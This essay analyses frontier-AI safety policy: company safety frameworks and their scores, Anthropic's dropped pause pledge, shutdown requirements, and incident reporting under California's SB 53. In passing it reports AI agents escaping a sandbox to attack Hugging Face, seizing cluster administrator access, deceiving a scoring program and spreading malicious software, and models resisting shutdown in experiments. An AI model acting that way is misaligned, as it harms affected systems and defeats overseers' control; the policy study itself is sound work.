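There is good evidence that detailed rules would become outdated quickly. Anthropic published eight versions of its safety plan between September 2023 and May 2026, four of them in 2026. The first version required a safety margin large enough to cover a sixfold increase in a model's scale. A year later, the company admitted that some of its tests had not been designed to establish this margin, and that its techniques could not predict it with confidence. A law that copied the requirement would have required the company to do something it did not know how to do.

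The same review shows the disadvantage of letting companies revise their own rules. Anthropic finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that this would avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. That may well be right, but outsiders have little way to tell whether a company changed a rule for good reasons or for its own convenience.

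### Twelve plans and 65 criteria

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed assessment of what the plans promise. The researchers, who work for the non-profit SaferAI, compared 12 companies' plans with 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each plan on each criterion, from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

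The criteria fall into four groups, which count equally towards the overall score.

| Company | Overall | Governance | Reducing risks | Analysing risks | Identifying risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
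| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% |
| Best practice from every plan combined | 54% | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% |

The last row describes an imaginary company that adopts the best commitment found in any plan on each criterion. Its score is

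*S* = Σ *w*ᵢ × *m*ᵢ

where *w*ᵢ is the weight of criterion *i* and *m*ᵢ is the highest score that any of the 12 companies achieved on it. The result, 54%, is three times the median. Most companies could therefore improve their plans a good deal by copying their peers. But on 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score belongs to a company outside the five that the researchers count as leading developers. Such a company may find it easier to promise restraint because it is further from having to exercise it.

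The gap is widest in governance, where other industries already have practices to copy, such as risk committees and internal audits. In risk analysis, even the best practices combined score only 39%, perhaps because nobody has yet developed good methods.

Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, and none stated both a size of harm and an acceptable probability. OpenAI described severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which is far above the state laws' thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion. xAI's figures of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion were much closer. Neither company said what probability of such harm it would accept.

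The plans also contain almost nothing on finding risks that nobody has thought of yet. Nine companies scored zero on this, and the other three scored no more than 10%. A process for spotting new risks might have helped OpenAI recognise the early signs of the attack on Hugging Face.

Measures against loss of control were the weakest of the protections, with a median score of 6%. Anthropic promised to develop an argument that its models were safe but did not explain how, and Google DeepMind wrote that it was "actively researching approaches". Yet SB 53 requires large developers to address the risk that a model used inside the company gets around internal oversight, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). The law can make companies describe their approach to this problem even when they have no solution.

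### What the scores leave out

The study scores written commitments, not conduct, so a careless company that promises a great deal can outscore a careful one with a short plan. xAI, for example, had promised to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish them. The model's results on hacking tests also exceeded thresholds in a draft of xAI's plan. The final version, published a month after the model, no longer included those thresholds.

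The scores also do not measure whether a commitment is adequate. A company can earn credit for a clear capability threshold even if it is set so high that a dangerous model would fall below it. The scoring requires judgement, although the researchers published their reasoning and the passages they relied on.

The benchmark is partly SaferAI's own. Three of the study's six authors helped write the framework behind the criteria, so a low score means that a plan is far from SaferAI's ideal, not necessarily that the company is dangerous. SaferAI also helped G42 write its plan, which came third. Some companies may have written their plans for a different purpose, since METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that NVIDIA's and Cohere's plans do not focus solely on catastrophic risk.

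Small differences in rank mean little. Meta scored one point more than Google DeepMind, but AI Lab Watch, a project that also considers what companies do outside their plans, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The low scores across the industry are a more reliable finding because they do not depend on a few close judgements.

The SaferAI scores mostly describe plans written before California's law took effect in January 2026. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies, and these were the grades for their safety plans:

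| Company | Grade |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | B− |
| OpenAI | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C |
| Meta | C− |
| xAI | D |
| Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai | D− |
| DeepSeek, Mistral | F |

The five highest-graded companies had published or updated fuller plans as American and European deadlines approached, which suggests that the laws encouraged companies to write more. But the index found that the plans had "weak teeth", because they sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear account of who decides. The other four had not published full plans.

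The index used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence, so it is only a partly independent check on the SaferAI study. It also relied mainly on what companies disclosed. It still shows that outsiders can find weaknesses in published plans, which supports the premise about exposure, but companies do not always fix the weaknesses found.

### Promises that became weaker

Two companies revised their plans while Stelling and colleagues were studying them, and in both cases some commitments became weaker.

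| Company | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Outside experts will test the safeguards | No commitment to outside testing of safeguards |
| xAI | Notify law enforcement immediately | "May notify" law enforcement |
| Google DeepMind | Threshold for AI research includes doubling the rate of progress of 2020–2024 | Threshold is "substantially accelerating" progress, with no figure |
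| Google DeepMind | The company will update its safety arguments | It may do so "if deemed necessary" |
| Google DeepMind | Names three internal councils | Refers to an "appropriate governance function" |

The new wording makes a broken promise harder to identify. If a plan says that a company "may" call the police, the company can decide not to and still comply. The researchers found no clear justification for the changes, but a change in wording does not prove that a company became less careful. Google DeepMind, for example, may have found that its figure for AI research was arbitrary.

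Several plans also tie a company's precautions to what its competitors do. Google DeepMind's plan allows the company to consider how much risk a model adds to the risk from competitors' models, and Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. This is reasonable if a dangerous ability is available elsewhere. But if every company uses the same reasoning, each release lowers the standard for the next. Ten models could each add little to the risk from the other nine, even if the total risk was large.

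### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's first plans described a commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections. Many readers took this as a promise to pause if necessary, even if other developers did not. Anthropic removed the language on 24 February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect.

The promise had always had an exception. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version was much broader, allowing weaker protections if another company had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards.

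Anthropic's main reason for the change was competition. It argued that if it stopped while less careful companies continued, they would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

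The argument depends on Anthropic using its lead more responsibly than its rivals would, which is hard for outsiders to verify and which any company could say of itself. It also depends on how far a pause would set the company back, since a delay of a few weeks to finish a filter would do so much less than stopping for years.

Critics saw the change as a broken promise. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some observers now consider AI companies' safety commitments worthless. Williams and Freund were also critical at first, because a company that had promised to pause would have badly damaged its reputation by releasing a model without adequate protections. They came to view the change more favourably because they had never thought a pause likely, and because the new plan requires Anthropic to explain its decisions in Risk Reports. If the company had kept the promise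 and then used the exception, they argue, it would have had an incentive to understate the risk its models added.

The case for honesty is persuasive, but Risk Reports are a weaker safeguard than a pause. Anthropic can conclude in a report that the risk is unacceptably high and still explain why it is going ahead. The company also writes the reports itself, and outside review is required only in narrow circumstances.

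Anthropic kept its existing protections and promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's better protections at similar cost, but Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own plans. By June, according to the Future of Life Institute's index, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped commitments to pause. The index does not establish whether they were following Anthropic or responding to the same competition.

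### A standard written by the company

SB 53 turns a company's plan into a legal standard for its conduct. ARI, an American group that wants stronger rules, objects that the law allows a company to write that it does almost nothing about a risk because it considers the risk unimportant. A company can drop a commitment by publishing a new plan without it. It must publicly justify material changes, but the law does not require the justification to be a good one.

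The maximum fine of $1 million is also small, at less than 0.2% of any large developer's yearly revenue. A company with yearly revenue of $500 million takes in about $9.6 million a week. If a promised safety measure would delay a release by a week and cost the company just over a tenth of that week's revenue, a single fine would cost less than the delay. Fines for several violations, or damage to the company's reputation, could cost more.

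These rules may discourage ambitious plans. If two companies take the same precautions but one promises more, that company has more ways to break the law. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise a company to promise only what it is sure to do.

Anthropic's documents are at least consistent with this. In December 2025, the company published a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its voluntary policy, to meet its legal duties. Stelling and colleagues scored the voluntary policy instead because it was more comprehensive. If SB 53 applies only to the compliance document, which seems likely, the company can change the voluntary policy without breaking the law. The two documents presumably also cover different risks, because the voluntary policy dropped radiological and nuclear weapons in February 2026, while the law still includes them.

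Defenders of the law see the plans as a first step. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policies, because companies design their own precautions and explain them, and government bodies can check what they say. ARI responds that California has no systematic way of checking and would have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. How well the law works will also depend on how much detail California demands, which *Trust but Verify* lists among the state's choices in implementing it.

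A legal minimum would address the competition problem more directly. Anthropic dropped its promise because its rivals had not made the same one, and a law that holds each company only to its own promises doesn't solve that problem. The EU's Code of Practice is closer to a common standard, since companies that sign it must give the AI Office a plan that meets specified criteria.

### Pollution, food and the Nimrod inquiry

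The best evidence that compulsory planning can work comes from pollution control. In the 1990s, 14 American states required factories to review their use of toxic chemicals and plan how to reduce the risk. In *Are management-based regulations effective?*, Bennear (2007) studied about 31,000 factories across the country. Those required to plan reduced their toxic releases more than the others did, and were more likely to cut pollution at its source.

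Massachusetts law required factories only to make plans, not to carry them out or publish them. In one survey that Coglianese and Lazer cite, about 80% of factories still reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. Planning probably worked because it helped factories find savings, since a factory that wastes less of a chemical also buys less of it.

This applies only partly to AI. A developer that has to write a plan may discover inexpensive improvements, such as closing a gap in its monitoring, and make them willingly. It has less reason to withhold a profitable model, because it would bear the cost while the public got most of the benefit. Researchers could also compare the factories' regular emissions from year to year, although *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* notes that monitoring could raise or lower the releases that factories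 report, depending on whether regulators can verify the figures. AI developers have no equivalent measure of catastrophic risk.

Food safety is a closer comparison, because companies may not profit enough from either planning or precautions. American meat processors have to identify the points where contamination could occur, set limits for each and record whether they stay within them. The government also has inspectors in the plants, can review the records, and has set its own limits for *Salmonella* and *E. coli*. Even so, a government audit in 2002 found that inspectors often lacked the expertise to judge the plans. California would need people who can judge plans for frontier models, and most experts on those models work for the companies that develop them.

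A safety document can fail even when it covers a specific, well-understood machine. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in 2009 that the people who prepared it had missed the key dangers. They had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work largely as paperwork.

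The criticism applies more directly to Anthropic's Risk Reports than to its plan, because a safety case is an argument about a particular system, while an AI safety plan mostly describes what a company will do. AI developers have a commercial reason to conclude that a model is ready, although they don't have decades of safe operation to make them complacent. Publication lets outsiders look for dangers the company has missed, but only if the documents contain enough detail about the model and its protections. Companies often leave out such details for security or commercial reasons.

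## Shutdown requirements

A shutdown requirement applies when a developer's safety plan has failed to prevent harm and a model is already doing something dangerous. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, and no later state bill has included such a requirement. The idea returned in another form in 2026, when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and a committee of British MPs called for a power to halt the deployment of dangerous AI.

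### Three meanings of "kill switch"

People use the phrase "kill switch" for three different things:

- a developer's technical ability to stop a model
- a developer's duty to stop it under stated conditions
- a government's power to order a stop

The ability to stop an AI system, the knowledge that it needs to be stopped, and the authority to order a stop can each exist without the others. OpenAI could have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but its staff did not know there was anything to stop. A government can also order a stop that the developer cannot carry out, for example after thousands of people have downloaded a model's weights.

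The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in its final text, defines full shutdown as "the cessation of operation" of the training of a covered model, the copies of that model "controlled by a developer", and all derivatives that the developer controls. Derivatives include unmodified copies, versions with a limited amount of further training, and copies combined with other software. The bill required a developer to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before starting to train a covered model. It did not define "promptly" or prescribe a method. A developer shutting down a model had to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, such as a power grid that had come to depend on the model.

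The duty to shut a model down was less direct, because it depended on the developer's own safety plan rather than on a list of dangers in the bill. The plan had to describe in detail the conditions under which the developer would shut a model down, and the developer had to follow it. The Attorney General could sue a developer that broke the law and ask a judge for an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it.

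The bill also required the operator of a computing cluster to be able to shut down the machines on which a customer trained or ran models, if that customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. *SB 1047*, an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes this as one of the bill's "know your customer" rules. The rule applied to clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster at that threshold would take more than 11 days at full capacity to perform 10²⁶ operations, so its operator would have had time to notice a very large training run and end it if the developer could not or would not.

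### The argument and its premises

The case for requiring a shutdown capability has four premises:

1. Somebody notices the danger in time.
2. The developer can reach every copy that matters.
3. The system does not interfere with the shutdown.
4. Stopping does less harm than continuing.

The 2026 incidents mainly cast doubt on the assumption that someone will notice a problem in time to use a shutdown switch. OpenAI's staff discovered the attack on Hugging Face only after it was over, so a better switch would have made no difference. OpenAI says its monitoring system would have alerted staff in time, but it was not running on those tests. A law that requires a shutdown switch but not monitoring would not address this failure.

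It is harder to say whether the system will interfere with a shutdown. Models have resisted shutdown or replacement in some staged experiments, but critics object that the scenarios were contrived and do not show how models behave in ordinary use.

Researchers also describe a theoretical difficulty called the shutdown problem. Suppose an agent's design assigns a value of 1 to finishing a task and *s* to being switched off first. If *s* is less than 1, the agent does better by preventing the shutdown, and if *s* is more than 1, it does better by provoking one. If the values are equal, the agent has no reason to do either, but it also has no reason to keep the switch working or to build one into other agents it launches. The argument shows that accepting shutdown is a separate property, which a developer has to design or train into a system. It does not predict that current models will resist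 shutdown, because developers do not give them a single explicit value of this kind.

A shutdown method outside the model, such as cutting the power or cancelling an agent's passwords, works without the model's cooperation as long as the agent does not control the power or password systems. That condition is not guaranteed, since in July 2026 OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters.

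The last premise, that stopping does less harm than continuing, depends on how much the developer has to stop and for how long. Suppose switching a model off costs its developer and users $20 million a day, and the danger is a $1 billion loss that the shutdown would certainly prevent. The shutdown is worthwhile if the probability of that loss is greater than the cost of the shutdown divided by $1 billion, which is 2% for a one-day shutdown.

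| What the developer stops | Cost | Break-even probability of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| One customer's agents, for a day | $20,000 | 0.002% |
| The whole model, for a day | $20 million | 2% |
| The whole model, for 18 days | $360 million | 36% |

SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown, but not more limited measures such as suspending one account or cutting one group of agents off from the internet. Developers would have remained free to build these limited controls, which would be more useful for most incidents because a developer can use them on a faint suspicion. A developer that can only shut everything down has good reason to hesitate until the evidence is strong, and by then it may be too late.

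### Four cases

The value of a shutdown depends on where the dangerous copy is and on whether the harm still needs the model.

| Case | Copies the developer can reach | Effect of a full shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| A runaway agent on the developer's own computers | All of them, unless the agent has copied itself elsewhere | Ends the activity |
| Stolen weights | Its own, but not the thief's | None on the thief |
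| An openly released model | Its own, but not other people's downloads | Ends only the developer's own service |
| Dangerous advice already given to an attacker | All of them | None on the advice |

The requirement best fits a runaway agent, because the developer owns or rents the machines and can turn them off without anyone else's permission. Even then, a shutdown interrupts the behaviour without correcting it. Restarting the model without changing its training, permissions or task would risk a repeat, as OpenAI found when it erased the message board and new agents created another. A shutdown also does not undo what an agent has already done elsewhere. Switching off Claude Mythos 5 would not have removed its malicious software package from the outside systems that had installed it.

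If a model is stolen, the developer does not control the thief's copy. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists the difficulty of stopping a model's capabilities from spreading as one of three problems that set frontier models apart for regulators. SB 1047's rule for computing clusters would have done little to stop a thief from running a stolen model, because running a model takes far less computing power than training one. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 200 billion operations to produce one token. Producing a thousand tokens a second would take about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, which is 1/500,000 of the capacity of the smallest cluster the bill would have covered.

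A full shutdown after a theft could even make things worse. The thief would still have the model, while customers who use it to find and repair flaws in their software would lose it. The useful precautions come before the theft, and SB 1047 separately required developers to protect their models against intruders, including sophisticated and well-funded ones.

A developer that openly releases a model's weights loses control of the model, just as it would if the weights were stolen. Because release is the developer's choice, the important decision is whether to release the weights at all. The best open-weight models are only months behind the frontier, so open-weight models will have most dangerous abilities fairly soon after those abilities first appear.

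If an attacker has saved a model's instructions for making a weapon, shutting down every copy of the model will not delete them. A shutdown could deny the attacker further help, such as help fixing mistakes in the laboratory, but closing the attacker's account would do that with far less disruption. Once the attacker has the information, only obstacles outside the model remain, such as checks on orders of synthetic DNA.

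A shutdown requirement is relevant to two of the harms named in the state laws: an AI system evading its developer's control, and a model carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight. It has very little to do with a model helping people make biological or chemical weapons, the threat that legislators mention most often.

### The objections to SB 1047's clause

SB 1047's definition of a full shutdown covered only copies of a model that the developer controlled. Critics argued that the shutdown clause would end open releases, since no developer can switch off a model on somebody else's computer. But the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a favourable guide to the bill from August 2024, explains that there was "no full shutdown requirement for open weight models outside the developer's control".

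The reply is correct about the shutdown clause, but open-source developers still had some reason to worry about the bill, though they often blamed the wrong clause. Another clause banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it took account of harm from modified copies. A developer that could never recall its model might have found this test harder to pass. The exemption also has a drawback, because the shutdown requirement has no effect on the models that are hardest to stop.

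The other main objection was that a shutdown was technically infeasible. A shutdown in June 2026 largely answered this for models that run on their developer's servers. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and the company disabled both models for all customers the same day. Its other models stayed available. Anthropic also asked Amazon, whose cloud service offered the two models, to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*.

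This was less than a full shutdown as SB 1047 defined it, which would also have stopped training and the copies that the company used internally. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic cut off everyone "to ensure compliance", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The company could stop a whole model within hours, but it apparently had no quick way to cut off only the users the order covered.

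### Removal from later bills

California's legislature dropped the shutdown duty in SB 1047 for reasons other than evidence that it would fail. Governor Newsom objected in his veto message that the bill covered only the largest models and treated harmless and risky uses alike. Those objections would apply to any duty in the bill. The expert group he then appointed concentrated on transparency, incident reports and which developers to cover, and SB 53 followed its advice. The California State Assembly's July 2025 analysis calls SB 53 a "light-touch approach" that relies on disclosure by the largest developers.

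Shutdown remained in the bill for a while as a disclosure requirement. Under the amendments in that analysis, a developer's safety plan had to state whether the company could promptly shut down the copies it owned and controlled, but the company did not need to have that ability. The committee limited the duty to models under the developer's control because nobody can fully shut down an open-weight model. That is a sound reason for the limit, but closed models had no shutdown mandate either, because the bill as a whole prescribed very few precautions.

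The enacted version of SB 53 dropped the disclosure too. It requires a plan to describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, but it does not mention shutdown. A company that chooses to include a shutdown procedure in its plan would have to follow it. New York and Illinois adopted California's approach, so their laws do not require a shutdown procedure either.

A disclosure rule would have placed almost no burden on developers. It would have shown which companies said they could promptly stop their models, but not whether they had ever tried. A shutdown mechanism is weak protection if it has not been tested, and the state laws do not require tests. SB 1047 did not explicitly require them either, though it did require developers to review their safety plans every year.

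### Critical infrastructure

Some laws instead regulate whoever uses AI to run important equipment. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 is mainly a law against restrictions on computing, but one section covers critical infrastructure that an AI system controls in whole or in part. The bill as introduced would have required the operator to be able to disable the system's control and return the equipment to human control within a reasonable time. The enacted law requires only a risk management policy that takes account of recognised standards. The EU's AI Act has a stronger rule for high-risk systems, including those that serve as safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity. The people who oversee such a system must be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure.

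These rules avoid several of the difficulties with SB 1047's clause. A power company knows which machines it is running, can reach all of them, and can practise working without the AI. The rules apply equally to closed and open-weight models because they cover the equipment rather than the weights. They also make it safer for a developer to shut a model down, because essential services would have a way to continue without it. However, they protect only the equipment they cover, so they would not have stopped OpenAI's agents, which were not running anybody's infrastructure.

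### The export-control order of June 2026

The order to Anthropic is the clearest example so far of a government stopping a frontier model. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which notifies a particular company that it needs a licence. Anthropic needed a licence to export or transfer its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. The department later allowed access for specific trusted partners. Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the order stayed in force for 18 days, until 30 June.

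The government did not publish the order or its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis. That law lets the department require licences for activities that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction, and officials had often used it to restrict sales of computer chips to China. Applying it to everyone who was not American was unprecedented. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) adds that the order applied technology transfer laws to merely using a model, which raises doubts about whether the government had the authority.

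Anthropic said that the government was worried about reported ways of getting around the models' safeguards. The company described the weaknesses as minor and common to other companies' models, and argued that applying the same standard across the industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument has some merit. Researchers have repeatedly got past the safeguards of leading models, so a workaround does not by itself show that one model is more dangerous than the rest. The government would have had to show that these workarounds gave people access to something unusually harmful, and it presented no public evidence on whether they did.

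The order was also badly matched to a catastrophic risk because nationality is a poor guide to who will misuse a model. If Anthropic had been able to separate its users by nationality, an American attacker could have kept using Fable 5 while a foreign hospital lost access. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality, which would cost money without making any model safer.

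People on both sides of the debate over AI regulation criticised the order, according to Reuters' *US order cutting access to Anthropic’s AI models sparks criticism* (2026). Just Security notes speculation that the government was singling Anthropic out, since the Department of War had declared the company a supply-chain risk in February. It suggests that officials could end the speculation by publishing what the threat is and what steps would remove it. It adds that without broader safety rules, the government may have no option but to issue private orders to individual companies.

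### Powers in Europe and Britain

Other governments have or want powers with clearer legal limits.

| Source of the power | Who decides | Ground | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | "Necessary and appropriate" | Supply of a model in the EU |
| US export-control order | Commerce Department | National security, with no published reasons | Access by foreign nationals |
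| SB 1047 (vetoed) | A court, at the Attorney General's request | A violation of the bill | Whatever conduct the court prohibits |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | A court, at the Commerce Department's request | A "foreseeable, imminent risk" of very large harm | Release or use of a model |
| United Kingdom | Nobody at present | None | Nothing |

The EU's power is the broadest that a legislature has enacted. The Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall it, and can fine a company that refuses. Because this power covers the European market and not the computers that run the model, a developer could comply by blocking European customers and go on running the same model in an American data centre. The customers' location may make little difference to the danger of a biological attack or a runaway agent.

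Before the incidents of 2026, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, had proposed that ministers should be able to demand information from AI companies, direct their actions and restrict access to models during a crisis, as summarised in Burges Salmon's *Preparing for AI emergencies*. In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took up a similar proposal in *Guardrails for growth*, which lists ten gaps in Britain's rules, including the lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment. AISI can test models, but it is not a regulator and its work depends on companies' cooperation. A developer could release a model even if AISI considered it too dangerous.

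The committee treats open releases as a separate gap, under the heading of irreversible release. This is sensible because a power to halt deployment has no effect on weights that have already been released. The committee also identifies a gap in controls on training and internal use, and calls for "enforceable containment", which addresses the runaway agent more directly than a power over public deployment would.

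The committee's recommendations do not bind the government, and a British law would have limited reach in any case. The committee acknowledges that most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. Ministers could stop a company from offering a model in Britain, but they would need help from the government of the country where the model runs to shut it down.

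## Independent checks and incident reports

Tests, safety plans and shutdown powers all depend on someone knowing what a model can do or has done, and usually only the developer's staff know. Lawmakers try to get this information out through outside evaluation of models, audits of companies, incident reports, and protection for employees who raise concerns.

### Checking a model and checking a company

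An outside evaluator tests whether a model is dangerous, while an auditor checks whether a company did what the law and its own plan require. A company that follows a weak plan will therefore pass an audit even if its model could help somebody make a weapon, and one with a harmless model can fail because it skipped a review. Outsiders may also assess a company's argument that its models are safe, or investigate an incident.

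| Kind of check | Question | Example | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | Can the model do something dangerous? | The tests in the Massachusetts Senate's bill | The model, preferably without safeguards |
| Compliance audit | Has the company followed the law and its plan? | Yearly audits in Illinois from 2028 | Internal records and staff |
| Review of a risk report | Does the evidence support the company's conclusion? | METR's reviews of Anthropic | The unredacted report and the data behind it |
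| Incident investigation | What happened, and why? | The study of the Hugging Face attack by METR and Redwood Research staff | Transcripts and logs |

### The case for compulsory disclosure

Developers know far more about their models than regulators do, but disclosing what they know could help competitors, invite lawsuits or embarrass the company. A legal duty to disclose may bring out facts that would otherwise stay private. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis of a California bill on AI auditing, gives an older example from the 1980s, when American Airlines supplied other airlines with a booking program. An audit found that the program always listed American's own flights first, even when they were longer or more expensive.

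Disclosure duties, like other process rules, take less proof of danger to justify than a ban. But they still require evidence that the information will be accurate, reach someone who can act on it, and arrive before the harm occurs.

How soon an incident report has to arrive depends on its purpose. *Trust but Verify* presents SB 53 mainly as a source of evidence for later policy, and that evidence can be useful months after an event. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* gives incident reports the more ambitious purpose of letting governments step in before an incident becomes a catastrophe, which only works if the reports arrive within days or hours.

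### An incident report under SB 53

Developers send their reports to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The law's text in AGORA sets out the procedure:

1. A developer discovers a critical safety incident, which starts the clock.
2. It has 15 days to tell Cal OES when the incident happened, why it qualifies, what occurred and whether it involved internal use of a model. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.
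3. Cal OES must review the developer's report. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office does not have to review those reports.
4. Cal OES or the Attorney General may pass reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering trade secrets and security.
5. Every year from January 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the Governor a summary with anonymous, combined information.

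The public does not see the individual reports. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* web page links to a confidential portal for submitting them, and the law exempts them from public records requests. Even lawmakers may receive redacted copies, according to CalMatters (2025). Secrecy may make companies more candid, and it keeps details of unfixed security flaws from attackers. But it also prevents outsiders from checking the reports and other developers from learning from them.

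The law does not require Cal OES to act on an incident after reviewing the report, nor does it require developers to search for incidents. Anthropic's earliest known break-in happened in January 2026, but the company did not discover it until August. Even if the incident had been reportable, the 15-day reporting period would have begun only on discovery, seven months after the break-in. New York's rule gives developers less opportunity to delay reporting by not looking for incidents, because its deadline does not depend on discovery.

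### Results in the first year

By early December 2026, the system had not produced a public report. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the due date for the first yearly summary and lists no summaries as filed. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told a hearing on 10 August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

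At the same hearing, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES said the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report. He is clearly right about three of the law's four triggers.

| Trigger in SB 53 | Did the Hugging Face attack meet it? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights that causes death or injury | No, nobody was hurt |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | No, the damage was far too small |
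| Loss of control that causes death or injury | No, OpenAI lost control but nobody was hurt |
| A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The deception trigger does not apply in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* leaves out this trigger and reports that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. This claim is doubtful, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking rather than deception.

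The stronger reason not to apply the trigger is that the agents seem to have directed most of their deception at a scoring program, not at people. Snow testified before the outside investigators published this finding, so there was still little public evidence about the deception when the state gave its view.

*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* notes that late amendments limited reportable loss-of-control incidents to those causing death or bodily injury. Without that condition, OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack. The public learned about the year's main incidents through means other than reports required by the law.

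| Incident | How it became public |
|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible |
| First three Anthropic incidents | Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's announcement and disclosed them on 30 July |
| Fourth Anthropic incident, January | Anthropic found it while preparing transcripts for METR and disclosed it in September |
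| Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's test, July | AISI published a report on 4 August |
| Hijacking of a German website, May | Reuters linked it to OpenAI's agents months later |

Voluntary disclosure arguably worked. OpenAI went public two days after its staff discovered the attack, well within the law's 15 days. But the German case came out through journalism, and a company's silence does not show that nothing has happened. The disclosures also led to better precautions. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI no longer allows internet access as standard in its hacking tests.

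A mandatory report would have come too late to stop the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff discovered the attack six days after it ended, so a 15-day deadline would have fallen on 3 August, and New York's 72-hour deadline on about 22 July. A duty to report near misses might have alerted the state to the agents' messages in late May, when an OpenAI team first noticed them, six weeks before the attack. It would also produce many reports of harmless oddities, so Cal OES would need staff who could tell which reports mattered, which OpenAI's own staff had failed to do.

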